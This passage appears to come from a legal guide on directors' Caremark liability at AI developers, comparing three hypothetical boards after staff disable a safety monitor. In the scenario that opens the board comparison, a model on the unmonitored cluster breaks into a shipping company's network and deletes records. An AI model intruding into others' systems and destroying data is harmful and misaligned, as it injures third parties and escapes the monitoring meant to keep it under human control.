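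Some companies have a lawyer attend the whole safety discussion and mark all of it privileged. A court may reject the claim of privilege, and if it accepts the claim, the directors can't easily use the discussion in their defence. Directors who claim they acted properly because they followed counsel's advice may have to disclose that advice.

Even well-separated advice may not stay secret from stockholders. In a 2014 case about alleged bribery at Walmart's Mexican subsidiary, the Delaware Supreme Court applied an exception to privilege for stockholders who show good cause, and upheld an order that gave a stockholder some privileged documents. Counsel should write every memorandum to the board assuming that a judge may one day read it.

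### Three boards and the same incident

Suppose three Delaware companies suffer the same incident. Each is a covered developer with seven directors, and each has a safety framework promising that a monitor will watch every model above the cyber threshold. In June 2027, staff at each company switch off the monitor on one research cluster because it slows their work. On 4 October, a model on that cluster breaks into a shipping company's network and deletes records. Each developer pays $260 million to settle claims, and California sues it for violating its framework. A stockholder of each company then inspects the board's records and brings a Caremark claim.

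The boards had received very different information:

| | Board A | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How directors heard about safety | The chief executive raised it when he chose | A committee received a four-page report every six months | The full board received a quarterly report, and a safety committee met every six or seven weeks |
| Records from the previous two years | Two short updates in eight board meetings | Four reports, with questions, completed actions and the committee's summaries to the board | Eight full reports, with detailed minutes |
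| What directors knew about the monitor | Nothing | Nothing; a July report wrongly said that every monitor was working | On 29 July all seven read that it was off and that this broke the framework |

The predictions below are inferences from cases about other industries. They assume that the stockholder must show that at least half the directors could not impartially judge a request to sue.

#### Board A

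The stockholder would say that Board A had no safety committee, no schedule and no required reports. The chief executive mentioned safety twice in two years, each time to announce good test results before a launch. Suppose California's lawsuit also reveals that employees had made two anonymous disclosures about poor testing in 2026. The law required the company to share them with directors, but nothing in the board's records shows that it did.

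The directors would answer that they did hear about safety, from the person who knew most about it. The company had a published framework and a large safety team. SolarWinds' directors won even though there had been only one committee briefing in two years.

The first-prong claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss. Board A closely resembles Blue Bell's board, and in both cases managers chose favourable news to pass on to the directors. SolarWinds differed because it had made two committees responsible for cybersecurity, and no statute specified how it had to protect its network. The main uncertainty is whether a judge would treat two updates from the chief executive as a bad reporting system or as no system. The defence would be considerably stronger if the minutes showed that directors had asked for those updates and questioned him about them.

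The claim against the directors under the second prong would probably fail, because no warning about the monitor reached them. If the chief executive had known that the monitor was off, he would have failed as an officer to report a red flag, and his knowledge would also count against him as a director. But it would not show that the other six directors had acted in bad faith.

#### Board B

The strongest allegation against Board B is that two reports a year were too few for a company that changes its models every month. The stockholder would add that no committee member could judge the technical evidence, that the committee accepted the head of safety's word about the monitors, and that competitors had dedicated safety committees. The July report was also wrong about the control that failed.

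The directors would point to a charter that named model safety, four reports delivered on schedule, and minutes recording their questions and what happened afterwards. They had asked about monitoring in January and received a list of the systems covered, and it was management that made the mistake in July.

A court would probably dismiss the claim under both prongs. Board B made its own effort to learn about the risk, and the failure of its system does not prove bad faith, as the court held for AmSouth's directors in *Stone*. The board also did not ignore a warning, since the only report on the monitor was reassuring.

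Small changes in the record could make the case much closer. If the committee had cancelled two of its four meetings, the committee would look more like Kandi's. If three reports in a row had marked monitoring as "unknown" and no director had asked why, the stockholder could argue that the directors had chosen not to find out, though those unanswered reports would still be weaker evidence than a reported breach.

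Board B would probably win, but that is weak evidence that its oversight was good. The board had no way to discover that management's report was wrong, and an internal audit of the monitors might have prevented the attack.

#### Board C

The case against Board C comes almost entirely from its own papers. On 29 July, the directors read that the monitor was off, that this broke the framework and that the law required the company to follow the framework. The minutes read, "The Board noted the exception." The safety committee received the same information on 9 September and also noted it. Neither the board nor the committee set a deadline or restricted the model. The attack came from that cluster 67 days after the July meeting.

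The directors would say that they had built one of the best reporting systems in the industry and had dealt with dozens of other problems that year. They would argue that they saw a gap on a single cluster, expected managers to repair it and misjudged the urgency, which was poor judgement rather than bad faith.

A first-prong claim would almost certainly fail, since the stockholder's own complaint would describe the reporting system in detail. The second-prong claim would probably go forward. According to Justia's *Delaware Court of Chancery Opinion Summaries*, a similar claim in the eXp case survived because directors had allegedly failed to respond in good faith to clear red flags. Board C's red flag was a written report of a continuing legal breach that led directly to the harm.

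Boeing's directors, who won in 2026, had also read about a persistent problem, but their papers showed managers working on it. Board C's papers after July describe no response. The result could change if the records showed that managers had told directors a repair was under way and when it would be finished. A court might then see the directors' silence as misplaced trust. Directors who ordered the cluster closed on 29 July and later learned that managers had disobeyed would have a much stronger defence, provided they acted on what they learned.

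If the complaint survived a motion to dismiss, the stockholder would still have to prove at trial that Board C acted in bad faith, meaning that the directors understood the breach was continuing and consciously did nothing about it. Directors could testify that they had misunderstood the July report, and a judge might believe them.

The number of directors who knew also matters. If only the three committee members had seen the July report, the second-prong claim would directly threaten three of the seven directors, one too few to make up half the board. The stockholder would then have trouble getting past the rule that the board decides whether to sue. This is a poor reason to confine bad news to the committee, because the other four directors would have less evidence that they had tried to oversee the risk and would lose the chance to correct the committee's mistake.

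### Whether fuller records help plaintiffs

The best argument against keeping detailed records comes from Board C, whose papers gave the stockholder the dates, the breach and proof that every director knew. A general counsel might conclude that shorter minutes and oral briefings would have been safer.

Without papers and minutes, Board C's directors might have been safer under the second prong, but they would have lost their nearly complete defence to the first-prong claim and been in a position closer to Board A's. They would then have had to explain why a company that documents its spending and product plans kept almost no record of its most dangerous risk.

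Detailed formal records can also limit what else a stockholder sees. According to the Delaware Supreme Court, quoted in a Chancery ruling published by Midpage, a company that documents its actions in minutes and resolutions can probably satisfy an inspection demand with those alone. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* similarly says that SB 21's protections favour companies with thorough and consistent board documents.

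This advantage is smaller than it was before 2025. Dayforce's missing minutes did not give stockholders access to its directors' emails, so a company with thin minutes now faces less risk from an inspection. But section 220 does not limit the evidence a stockholder can obtain once a lawsuit is under way. If thin minutes help a claim survive a motion to dismiss, the emails may be disclosed anyway, with no formal record to put them in context.

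Full records therefore strengthen a board's defence under the first prong whatever happens later, but they can increase its exposure under the second. That happens mainly if directors learn of a legal breach or serious danger and fail to act, which they have considerable control over.

A board with 60 open actions can lose track of one through carelessness, and a plaintiff will call the lapse deliberate. Directors can reduce this risk by putting continuing legal breaches at the top of the list and not ending a meeting until each breach has an owner, a deadline and any necessary restriction on the model. They may reasonably decide to do nothing about a business risk, but not about a legal breach, and a sentence in the minutes giving their reasons will help them later.

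A company can test its records before a stockholder does. Each December, Merrow's committee could ask an outside lawyer who did not help write the minutes to draft the strongest possible complaint from that year's formal records. Half a day of reading should be enough to find a promised repair that nobody confirmed, a private session that was never recorded or a red flag that was never mentioned again. The committee can then finish the overdue work and record the completion date, without changing the earlier minutes.
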